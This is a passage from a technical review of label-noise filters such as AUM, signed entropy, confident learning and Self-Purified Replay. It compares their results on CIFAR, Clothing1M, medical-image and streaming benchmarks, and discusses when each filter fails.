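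| Dataset and noise | All data | Co-teaching | AUM | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 25.0% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 63.3% | 19.3% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 62.5% | 39.8% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 76.2% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 44.8% |
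| CIFAR-100, 80% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 68.3% | 55.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, filtering cut the error from 43.3% to 12.5%, about 92% of the improvement a perfect filter would have given. At 80% noise, it achieved only 53% of the possible improvement. The comparison model was trained on all the data until the last epoch, so early stopping might also have achieved part of the improvement.

On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, training on the filtered data gave a slightly lower error than training on the clean examples alone. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that AUM also removed pictures that were already ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. The same explanation might apply at 40% noise, but there the difference is within the variation between runs.

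INCV, a filter based on repeated cross-validation, came closest to matching AUM on CIFAR-10, with an error at most 1.1 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-100, INCV's error was 6 to 9 points higher than AUM's.

Precision and recall were both at least 90% with heavy noise. All the filters in the comparison performed worst with light noise on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a similar dataset with 200 classes. This is partly because light noise leaves fewer mislabelled examples to find and more clean ones to flag by mistake. For example, a filter that catches 95% of the mislabelled examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones has a precision of 93% with 40% noise, but only 68% with 10% noise.

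Pleiss and colleagues compared AUM with mixture models fitted to the losses from the last of 150 epochs. By then, the network may have memorised many of the wrong labels, which would shrink the loss gap that a mixture model relies on. DivideMix, by contrast, first fits its mixture after 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. AUM used all 150 epochs, including the early ones. The results therefore show that AUM is better than a single late reading of the loss, but not that the margin is better than the loss, or threshold samples better than a mixture model, when both filters use the same epochs.

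### Results on real datasets

Nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong in most real datasets, so the only test is whether removing the flagged examples improves the final network. Pleiss and colleagues ran this test on six datasets. WebVision50 contains about 100,000 pictures from the first 50 classes of WebVision, and Clothing100K is a subset of Clothing1M. The other four are standard datasets with their published labels.

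| Dataset | Error, all data | Error after AUM | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 21.4% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Clothing100K | 35.8% | 33.5% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.0% | 31.8% | 13.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 48.6% | 19.9% |
| ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.4% | 2.7% |

The gains are much smaller than with synthetic noise, and there is no gain on ImageNet. Pleiss and colleagues attribute that to ImageNet's careful labelling, which left few errors to find. The results for WebVision50, Clothing100K and ImageNet each come from a single run. The WebVision50 gain of 1.6 points is therefore less certain than the CIFAR-100 gain of 1.2 points, which was several times the variation between runs.

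Pleiss and colleagues expected most of the labels in the flagged 13% of CIFAR-100 to be correct, but removing pictures that are merely ambiguous can also help a network. When they removed different amounts of CIFAR-100 in order of AUM, the error was lowest near the cut-off set by the threshold samples. Removing pictures at random always increased the error.

The distribution of AUMs also has a different shape on these real datasets. In the synthetic experiments with 40% symmetric noise, clean and mislabelled examples form two separate humps, but Pleiss and colleagues found no such division on the real datasets. A method that looks for two humps would be of little use there, while threshold samples always provide a cut-off, though not necessarily a good one.

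AUM can miss many wrong labels. On the full Clothing1M dataset, it removed 10.7% of the pictures and cut the network's error from 33.5% to 29.6%. Li and Zhu estimate that about 38.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so AUM found at most 28% of the wrong labels, even if every label it flagged was wrong. It also removed a smaller share of the full dataset than of the 100,000-picture subset. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that networks take longer to memorise a large dataset, which might make its wrong labels harder to detect, but they leave the question open.

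Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that other methods reached about 73% accuracy with a tenth of Clothing1M, compared with 67% for AUM. Pleiss and colleagues trained from scratch and discarded the flagged images, so the gap may be due more to the rest of the training procedure than to the filter.

### AUM with other loss functions

AUM is still a common baseline. Newer comparisons mostly use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, a filter with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 score of 66.7%.

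Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested AUM and confident learning on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. Confident learning splits the data into parts and judges each part with a network trained on the others. The last column of the table shows AUM with a changed loss function that ignores any example when the network gives its assigned class a probability of 2.5% or less.

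| Noise rate | Confident learning | AUM | AUM, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 88.2% |
| 20% | 62.8% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 68.0% | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 71.2% | 92.0% | 88.6% |

AUM did far better than confident learning, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Pellegrino and colleagues trained a 32-layer network for 150 epochs for AUM, whereas for confident learning they fine-tuned a pre-trained 34-layer network for ten epochs.

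The changed loss is meant to stop the network from learning labels that are implausible given its predictions. It greatly improved AUM with light noise but made it worse with heavy noise, so someone who doesn't know the noise rate could not be sure which version to choose. Another loss function in the study, which reduces the weight of implausible labels instead of ignoring them, raised the F1 score at all four noise rates, by at most 1.4 points.

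### Rare classes and calibration

Most tests of AUM use images and classes of equal size. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) compared AUM and nine other detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple automatic rules. One such rule marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The errors these rules make depend on the example, and they are harder to filter than random errors.

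George and colleagues used a validation set, instead of threshold samples, to choose how many examples to remove. Filtering usually improved the final classifier when the validation labels were correct. When they came from the same rules as the training labels, filtering did not improve the classifier, and removing nothing often appeared to be best. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, by contrast, noisy held-out labels were good enough to choose a stopping point. The errors in those runs were random, whereas an automatic rule makes the same mistakes in the training and validation sets, so a classifier that has learned those mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

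Clean examples of rare classes can also have low margins, because a model tends to be underconfident about those classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with text messages labelled as spam or legitimate, about 90% of them legitimate. The five messages with the lowest AUMs were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct.

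Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is correct. When a calibrated model gives a class a probability of 70%, that class should be correct about 70% of the time. Chibane and colleagues calibrated the model at every recorded stage of training and computed the margins from the adjusted probabilities instead of the logits used in the original AUM. With this change, three of the five most suspicious messages in the spam example were mislabelled, and two of those three were spam that the rules had marked as legitimate.

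AUM with one form of calibration gave a lower test loss than plain AUM on 15 of the 19 datasets, the same loss on 3 and a higher loss on 1. On a set of Amazon reviews, the test loss was 0.63 without filtering, 0.58 with plain AUM, 0.34 with calibrated AUM and 0.33 with a perfect filter. On 8 of the 19 datasets, plain AUM gave the same test loss as no filtering, to two decimal places.

The improvement depends on having some clean labels. A few dozen were enough for calibration to start helping, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, calibrated detectors did worse than the plain ones about as often as they did better. The final choice of settings also relied on a clean validation set. All the models were linear classifiers, so these results are not direct evidence about deep networks on images, but the problem with rare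 classes could well occur there too.

### The signed entropy integral

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also adds up evidence over training, but uses entropy instead of the margin. Entropy, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it is certain. In each epoch, the entropy counts as positive if the network predicts the assigned label and as negative if it predicts another class. The sum over all epochs is the signed entropy integral (SEI), and a low value suggests that the example is mislabelled.

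SEI and AUM can differ on what counts as strong evidence. For example, two pictures may both be labelled "dog". For the first, the network gives bird a probability of 0.90 and dog and cat 0.05 each. For the second, it gives bird 0.40 and dog and cat 0.30 each.

| Prediction | Margin | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently "bird" | −2.89 | −0.39 |
| Hesitantly "bird" | −0.29 | −1.09 |

AUM scores an example much worse when the network's prediction contradicts its label with high confidence than with low confidence, and SEI does the reverse. SEI is based on the idea that mislabelled examples keep the network uncertain for a long time, because their labels conflict with those of similar pictures.

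SEI did better than AUM in every direct comparison in the study by Li, Zheng and colleagues. They added label errors to three sets of medical images at five noise rates. With symmetric noise, SEI had the highest F1 score of 11 methods in all 15 settings, and AUM came second in 12 of them. The table gives some of the F1 scores. In the third row, the errors follow the mistakes of a trained classifier, and in the last two rows they occurred naturally.

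| Dataset and noise | AUM | SEI |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, symmetric 40% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Prostate tissue, symmetric 40% | 75.3% | 83.1% |
| Skin lesions, classifier-like 40% | 64.5% | 75.0% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100N | 74.5% | 81.4% |

On CIFAR-100N, three other methods also did better than AUM. All three use models pretrained on other data. One such model is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions.

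SEI's lead may be partly due to CLIP, the network Li, Zheng and colleagues used in their main experiments. When they replaced it with an ordinary 50-layer image classifier, SEI scored 57.6% to AUM's 57.2% on skin lesions with 20% classifier-like noise, and 65.1% to AUM's 66.0% with 30%. At 40%, SEI was still well ahead.

The cut-off may also contribute to the difference. SEI takes N/(K + 1) threshold samples for K classes, as AUM does, but uses their mean score as the cut-off instead of the 99th percentile. An F1 score measures the ranking and the cut-off together, so these results cannot show how much of the difference is due to entropy.

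The study more clearly supports using the whole training run. On skin lesions with 40% classifier-like noise, signed entropy had an F1 score of 57.9% when taken from the last epoch alone, 63.7% when taken from the middle epoch, and 75.0% when summed over all epochs.

### Checking a model that has already been trained

AUM needs margins recorded throughout training, so someone who has only a finished model and its training data would have to train again to compute it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for this case, called the label-swap audit, in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

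For each training example, the audit computes the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the network's weights, takes absolute values and rescales them to add up to one. The resulting pattern shows which weights the example would change most, but not the overall size of the change. As the network memorises a label, the whole gradient shrinks in proportion to one minus the probability of that label. Rescaling cancels that factor, so the pattern can remain after the loss has almost vanished. The audit then compares the pattern with the average pattern of each class, finds the closest class other than the assigned one, and recomputes the example's pattern with that class as the label. If the new pattern is closer to that class's average than the old pattern was to the assigned class's average, the audit flags the example.

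Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks for 40 epochs, by which time the networks had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. For one of the networks, the table shows how often each score ranked a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Label-swap audit, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 99.0% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
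| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 98.0% | 75.7% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 99.2% | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 93.2% | 79.9% | 91.2% |

The audit recovers most of the ability to detect wrong labels that the loss has lost by epoch 40. On the three sets with human labels, however, the plain loss at epoch 2 did better than the audit. On CIFAR-100N and the worst CIFAR-10N labels, with two types of network, the audit flagged only 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, though 94% to 98% of its flags were right. It takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 pictures, whereas AUM needs two partial training runs.

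Li, Fan and colleagues did not run AUM, so their results don't show which method is better. But if a pre-trained network's loss already separates the examples this well after two epochs, averaging the margin over a long run could make the ranking worse by adding many epochs of memorisation. A direct test would compare AUM over the first few epochs with AUM over the whole run.

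## When does the filter fail even with repeated training on fixed data?

Filters based on training dynamics treat a mismatch between a network's prediction and a label as evidence that the label is wrong. But the prediction can differ from a correct label because the example is hard, or match a wrong label because the network has learned the error. Training for more epochs does not necessarily help with either problem.

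### Errors that follow a pattern

Pleiss and colleagues tested AUM on asymmetric noise by putting the classes in a fixed order and relabelling a share of each class as the next class. If "dog" comes after "bird", every mislabelled bird is labelled "dog".

This makes the threshold samples less reliable. With symmetric noise, more birds are in the made-up class than carry any one wrong label, so the threshold samples fall between the clean and the mislabelled birds. Here, all the mislabelled birds get the same wrong label, and they soon outnumber the birds in the made-up class. The table repeats the earlier calculation for 4,500 birds, again assuming that the network has learned only how often birds carry each label.

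| Noise rate | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "dog" | Made-up class | Clean margin | Mislabelled margin | Threshold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,273 | 818 | 409 | +1.39 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
| 30% | 2,864 | 1,227 | 409 | +0.85 | −0.85 | −1.95 |
| 40% | 2,455 | 1,636 | 409 | +0.41 | −0.41 | −1.79 |

The threshold samples now have the lowest margins, so a cut-off based on them misses mislabelled birds. In this simple model, the threshold samples fall below the mislabelled ones once the noise rate exceeds one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10. Real margins vary around these values, and AUM uses the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' margins, which may be why it still works at 20% noise. At 40%, that percentile has to be twice as far above the typical threshold sample to catch the mislabelled ones.

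In the experiments, AUM had high precision and recall at 20% noise, but its recall was poor at 30% and 40%. The table gives the test error after filtering.

| Dataset and noise | All data | INCV | AUM | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 23.7% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 43.7% | 20.2% | 41.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 47.1% | 43.2% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 38.8% |

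On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, AUM was hardly better than no filtering, while the cross-validation method INCV more than halved the error. AUM had low recall, and mixture models fitted to the losses had recall about as low.

A better cut-off might recover some of this. In the calculation, clean birds still have positive margins and mislabelled ones have negative margins, so a cut-off of zero would separate them. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that threshold samples designed for this kind of noise might help, but they did not test any. But the ranking also gets less reliable. At 40% noise, the clean and mislabelled margins in the table are only 0.8 apart, compared with 4.4 under symmetric noise.

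Li, Fan and colleagues compare how confident learning performs under symmetric and asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, it ranked a mislabelled picture as more suspicious than a clean one 99.8% of the time. This fell to 91.9% when about the same share of labels was wrong but the errors followed the standard asymmetric pattern. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 96.7% with 60% symmetric noise, but only 69.1% with 40% asymmetric noise. In confident learning, the networks judge only pictures they have not trained on, so they could not have memorised those pictures' labels. They must have learned the mistakes as if they were properties of the classes.

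Using a network's internal features instead of its losses does not avoid the problem. One such filter, FINE, finds the main direction shared by the features of all examples with a given label, and scores each example by its squared projection onto that direction. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, calculate how well this works for two classes whose average features have equal length and are at an angle θ to each other. The average scores of clean and mislabelled examples differ by

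(1 − r) sin²θ / √((1 − r)² + 4r cos²θ)

where r is the ratio of mislabelled to clean examples with that label. At 40% noise, r is 2/3. The difference is then 1 for classes at right angles, but only 0.06 for similar classes at an angle of 30°. People tend to confuse similar classes, so their mistakes are likely to be the hard ones for such a filter.

### How systematic are human errors?

Pleiss and colleagues argue that a 40% noise rate is close to the maximum for this noise model, since at 50% an image of a bird is as likely to be labeled "dog" as "bird". Because AUM reduced errors on real datasets, they suspect that such heavy, systematic noise is not very common.

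CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have both human labels and known true ones, so researchers can measure the annotators' errors. Wei, Zhu and colleagues describe these errors as a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise. In CIFAR-10N, annotators swapped trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, while most other mistakes were rarer and more evenly spread. In CIFAR-100N, most classes had fewer than four common wrong labels. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A network that learns the most common label for pine trees will disagree with the correct labels, so a filter may well flag the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

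Such classes were exceptions, and AUM does fairly well on the two datasets overall. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters using an 18-layer network. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | No filtering | Co-teaching | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 77.9% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 88.2% |
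| CIFAR-100N | 52.8% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 45.7% | 59.0% | 61.3% |

AUM raised accuracy by eight or nine points on both human-labeled sets, even though about 40% of the labels in each are wrong. This supports Pleiss and colleagues' reply, especially since the worst CIFAR-10N labels contain more than twice as many errors as labels based on a single answer per picture would.

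But in Pan and colleagues' tests, AUM also helped with asymmetric noise, gaining 15.6 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2 points in the original test by Pleiss and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 setting is milder than the original, because it changes labels in only five of the ten classes, but the CIFAR-100 noise rate is the same. Pan and colleagues selected examples again after every epoch and used held-out data to choose the final model, whereas Pleiss and colleagues filtered once and then retrained. This difference in procedure may have contributed to the original failure on asymmetric noise.

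Human errors are also difficult because they tend to fall on confusing pictures. Wei and colleagues generated synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as the human ones, so the two sets differed only in which pictures were mislabelled. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, ordinary training scored 9.0 points lower with the human errors than with the synthetic ones. The network also memorised pictures more readily when the labels came from people. The difference in score was only 0.3 points for DivideMix, and it was small for every method on CIFAR-100N.

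*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) also found that matching the transition matrix isn't enough to imitate human noise. It estimated memorisation scores for CIFAR-10N labels, using one worker's answer per picture, and for synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. More of the synthetic errors than of the human errors had low scores. A low score is ambiguous, though, because the network may predict the wrong label without training on it, or may never fit that label.

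Errors between similar classes remain hard to find even with newer methods. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels are from the same broad group as the true label, such as another kind of tree. With a fully trained network, the label-swap audit by Li, Fan and colleagues found 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of the errors between groups.

The evidence on whether Co-teaching helps is mixed. Fan and Li found that it did worse than ordinary training on both CIFAR-100N and the worst CIFAR-10N labels, where it scored 62.3% against 67.7%. Pan and colleagues found gains of seven points or more on both. Some of Fan and Li's figures come from earlier work, so the disagreement is hard to explain. A 23-point difference for one method on the same labels suggests that training details can matter more than the choice of filter.

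### Hard and rare clean examples

A clean example from a rare class starts with a high loss because the network has few similar examples to learn from. If the filter rejects the example because of that loss, the network doesn't train on it, and the loss is likely to stay high.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, try to break this cycle by giving rarely selected examples another chance. One version of their method removes outliers from an example's recent losses, averages the rest, and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. In simplified form, the score is

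average loss − C √(ln(4t) / n)

where t is the number of recent losses, n is how often the network selected the example in that period, and C sets the size of the allowance. The examples with the lowest scores go into training.

As an invented example, let t = 10 and C = 0.5. A picture with an average loss of 1.2 that the network selected eight times scores 0.86. A picture with an average loss of 1.7 that the network selected only once scores 0.74, so it ranks ahead despite its higher loss. If the second picture is clean, training on it should lower its loss. Mislabelled examples get the same extra chances, so Xia and colleagues keep the allowance small.

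Xia and colleagues tested the new rule on MNIST after removing 99% of the digits 0 to 4, which left those digits as about 1% of the training set. With 10% asymmetric noise, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples that Co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those the new rule selected. The new rule's test accuracy was almost 30 points higher than that of any other method they compared. Its lead was about 5 points on a similarly unbalanced version of Fashion-MNIST, and at most 2.5 points over Co-teaching on ordinary CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. The benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on how unbalanced the classes are. They assumed that the noise rate was known.

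The same problem occurs in medical images, where rare conditions are often the important ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a skin-lesion dataset, with 20% instance-dependent noise. Clean examples in the largest class had much lower losses than mislabelled ones, but in two of the smaller classes they had higher losses than most of the mislabelled examples in the dataset. No single loss cut-off could have worked for all these classes. Chibane and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, filtering can remove a minority class altogether.

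Confidence Tracking, a method by Pan and colleagues, selects examples by how the model's predictions change during training instead of by the level of the loss. It tracks the gap between the probability of the assigned class and that of every other class, and keeps an example if all the gaps tend to rise. It checks for this trend with the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher.

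The invented margins in the earlier AUM example show why this could help. Across the ten pairs of epochs, the hard clean example's margin is always higher in the later epoch, while the mislabelled example's is higher in six pairs and lower in four. Confidence Tracking can therefore keep an example whose margin is low on average but rises steadily. But memorisation also makes the gaps rise, so the method still has to assess examples before the network memorises their labels.

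Confidence Tracking only adds examples to those another filter has already chosen. The table gives test accuracy for a mixture model and for AUM, each with and without Confidence Tracking.

| Labels | Mixture model | With tracking | AUM | With tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
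| CIFAR-100N | 60.2% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 86.6% | 87.3% | 86.2% | 87.3% |

On average over four kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, the mixture model kept 82.4% of clean examples with tracking, up from 69.3% without it, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Tracking helped AUM less, raising the share of clean examples it kept from 84.1% to 85.6%. The gains were largest with asymmetric noise, where hard clean examples and mislabelled ones have the most similar losses. These datasets have classes of equal size, so the results provide little evidence about rare classes.

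### When few labels are wrong

The tests of AUM showed that a filter's flags are less precise when noise is light. The loss of precision becomes severe at very low noise rates. The table shows the results on 50,000 examples for a hypothetical filter that catches 90% of mislabelled examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
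|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18,000 | 1,500 | 92% |
| 20% | 9,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 2,375 | 49% |
| 1% | 450 | 2,475 | 15% |

To reach 90% precision at a 5% noise rate, the filter can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the clean examples. Noise rates this low occur where experts label the data. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3% to 5% for radiologists.

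A test with human labels shows the same effect. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. Li, Fan and colleagues drew one label per picture, which made 5.2% of the labels in their audit wrong. After two epochs, several scores ranked a mislabelled picture as more suspicious than a clean one about 97% of the time, but the rules based on them flagged 8.9% to 9.7% of all pictures, so at most 58% of the flagged pictures could have been mislabelled. Flagging every picture whose label differed from the network's prediction would have selected 27% of all pictures, of which at most 19% could have been mislabelled.

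A more cautious filter can miss most of the wrong labels. On the fully trained network, 89% of the label-swap audit's flags were correct, but the audit found only 24% of the wrong labels. Many of the labels it missed were on pictures that people also found difficult.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged examples. If people check them by hand, 49% precision is useful because they would find 2,250 errors in 4,625 pictures, while the same number of random pictures would contain about 231. Automatic removal would reduce the noise rate from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also discard 5% of the clean data. That could be worthwhile if the discarded clean examples are ordinary, but not if most of them come from a rare class.

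Automatic removal can also raise test error. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, INCV removed 27.4% of the images, and test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. Pleiss and colleagues found a similar rise on ImageNet, from 24.2% to 29.5%, after INCV removed 7.4% of the images. AUM removed far less of ImageNet and did not cause a similar rise.

### Pre-trained image models

A network pre-trained on other images starts with useful features, so it can learn new classes in very few epochs. It can also fit wrong labels quickly. Arazo and colleagues saw this happen within a single epoch on Clothing1M. A filter then has less time to use the gap in loss between correctly and wrongly labeled examples.

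The study by Li, Fan and colleagues shows how the evidence changes over 40 epochs of fine-tuning. The table shows how many training pictures had a negative margin, meaning that one of their networks, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, assigned them to a class other than their label.

| Labels | Labels that are wrong | Negative margin, epoch 2 | Negative margin, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
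| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | about 0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

After two epochs, counting negative margins gives a good estimate of the noise rate on the noisy sets. By epoch 40, the same count gives a noise rate near zero. The loss ranking loses accuracy more slowly, falling from 98% to about 75% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels in the earlier comparison with the label-swap audit. Pre-training therefore does not remove the loss gap in these experiments, but it shifts the best time to measure the gap to very early in training.

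Two epochs can also be too early. In the last row of the table, nearly all the labels are correct, but the network's predictions differ from 8.8% of them because it has not yet learned every class. The problem was worse on Food-101N, whose labels come from the web. About 19% of the audited labels were wrong, but after two epochs the label-swap audit flagged 33% to 36%, and fewer than half of its flags were right. The network's accuracy on its training labels helps to show how far training has gone. If that accuracy is close to 100% on data that probably contains errors, the network has already memorised most of the errors.

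A late filter can still be better than none. Across 11 noisy settings, the vision transformer averaged 77.3% test accuracy without filtering. When Li, Fan and colleagues removed the pictures with the highest final loss and retrained the network, the average rose to 85.8%. Removing the same number of pictures with the label-swap audit raised it to 90.2%. But the loss-based filter used the audit's count of how many pictures to remove, so it would probably have done worse on its own.

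Another option is to use a pre-trained model without training it on the noisy labels. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) tested such a zero-shot detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with synthetic errors between classes that look alike. At 60% noise, it was far better than the detectors that relied on the noisy labels, but at 10% to 30% it was generally the worst of the five detectors. This is what the base rates would suggest, since the detector wrongly flags the same share of clean pictures however few labels are wrong.

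## Does the filter work when each example is seen only once?

AUM averages an example's margin over epochs, so in a single-pass stream it is only the margin measured when the example arrives. A single pass does have an advantage, because a filter can compute the loss before the network trains on an example, when the network cannot have memorised that example's label. Confident learning has to split the data and train several networks to get predictions for examples that a network has not trained on.

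Four obstacles make it hard to build a useful filter from such a reading. There is experimental evidence on the first two, but the other two are inferred.

### One margin instead of many

In the invented five-epoch example, a hard clean picture and a mislabelled one had the same margin after the first epoch, and only later epochs separated them. When Pleiss and colleagues tested real networks, different networks agreed much less on rankings by the margin from a single epoch than on rankings by AUM. Those networks trained repeatedly on fixed data, so the tests don't measure how much worse a filter would do in a stream.

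A margin measured in a stream could be less reliable than one measured after an ordinary epoch. At the end of an epoch, a filter can score every picture with the same partly trained network, but in a stream an untrained network scores the first pictures, so their margins mostly reflect its random starting weights. *ChronoSelect* warns that instability early in training has too much influence on methods that keep only a short record of each example. Label-correction methods face a similar problem. SEAL, for example, averages a network's predictions over all epochs, and *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such methods usually assume a labelled dataset prepared in advance.

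A filter could average the margins of several altered copies of the same picture. This would remove some of the randomness, but not the part that comes from the network's state at that moment.

### A cut-off fitted to few examples

A stream may deliver pictures in mini-batches of ten. With a 40% noise rate, an average of four per mini-batch are mislabelled, but two or six is not unusual. A filter that always kept the six pictures with the lowest losses would keep the right number in only a quarter of the mini-batches.

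Threshold samples have the same weakness. For 500 pictures and ten classes, AUM would use 500/11, or about 45, threshold samples, compared with 4,091 in the original CIFAR-10 test. The 99th percentile of 45 values is close to the highest value, so one or two odd pictures determine the cut-off. All 45 also have a 64% chance (0.99 to the power of 45) of falling below the true 99th percentile, which would make the cut-off too low. A mini-batch of ten pictures would provide no threshold samples.

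Several online methods therefore hold incoming pictures in a temporary store, called the delay buffer, until it contains a few hundred. They then train the network on those pictures many times before moving on, even though the stream passes only once.

### New classes start with a high loss

Suppose a network has learned to recognise birds and dogs, and pictures of ships begin to arrive. The probabilities in this table are invented.

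| Picture | Assigned label | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship (correct) | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Ship | bird (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Bird | ship (wrong) | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Bird | bird (correct) | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The small-loss criterion would keep the ship labelled "bird" and reject the ship labelled "ship". Rejecting the correctly labelled examples would keep their loss high, as with rare classes.

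This inversion can only happen when new and familiar labels arrive together. In many benchmarks, every label in a task is new. In a task on ships and trucks, for example, every picture is labelled "ship" or "truck", including the mislabelled ones. A ship labelled "ship" and a bird labelled "ship" both have a loss of 4.6, so the filter cannot distinguish them until the network has learned something about ships.

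The current task may also contain no correctly labelled birds to keep the mislabelled bird's margin low. In that case, only replayed birds or what the network has retained from earlier training can keep it low.

The table shows that the ranking can invert, but not how long the inversion would last. The network may need only a few steps to raise the probability it assigns to the new labels, especially if every picture in the task has a new label.

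### Scores from different moments

A loss of 1.5 is better than average early in a stream, when the average might be 2.2. Later, when the average has dropped to 0.4, the same loss suggests that the label may be wrong. A buffer that stores each example's score on arrival would treat an early and a late example with this loss as equally trustworthy.

Recomputing the scores solves this, but with a memory of 500 examples, each update requires running the network on all 500 again. By then the network has also trained on the stored examples, so a low loss may only mean that it has memorised their labels. Storing each example's rank among those that arrived with it would take less computation, but a rank among ten examples is unreliable for the reasons already given.

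The papers on the three main methods below (SPR, CNLL and PuriDivER) do not compare stored scores with recomputed ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### SPR: finding clean examples without the loss

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, by Chris Dongjoo Kim and colleagues, begins with an experiment on forgetting. They trained networks on noisy streams of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a replay buffer filled by reservoir sampling, and measured accuracy on the first task after each later task. This accuracy fell more sharply as the noise rate rose from 0% to 60%. On CIFAR-10, it dropped steeply early on at every noise rate.

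Kim and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled examples in the replay buffer cause the forgetting, but their measure cannot fully separate forgetting from learning wrong labels. Replaying a bird labelled "dog" could lower accuracy on birds by teaching the network a wrong answer, even if it had forgotten nothing.

Their method, SPR, keeps the labels out of most of the training:

1. Collect incoming pictures in a delay buffer, which holds 500 for CIFAR-10.
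2. Train an "expert" network on those pictures without their labels. It learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures.
3. Among the pictures with the same assigned label, measure how similar each picture's features are to the others', and use this to compute a centrality score.
4. Fit a two-part mixture model to the scores, and move the examples that are probably clean to a purified buffer.
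5. Train the main network on the pictures in both buffers, again without labels.

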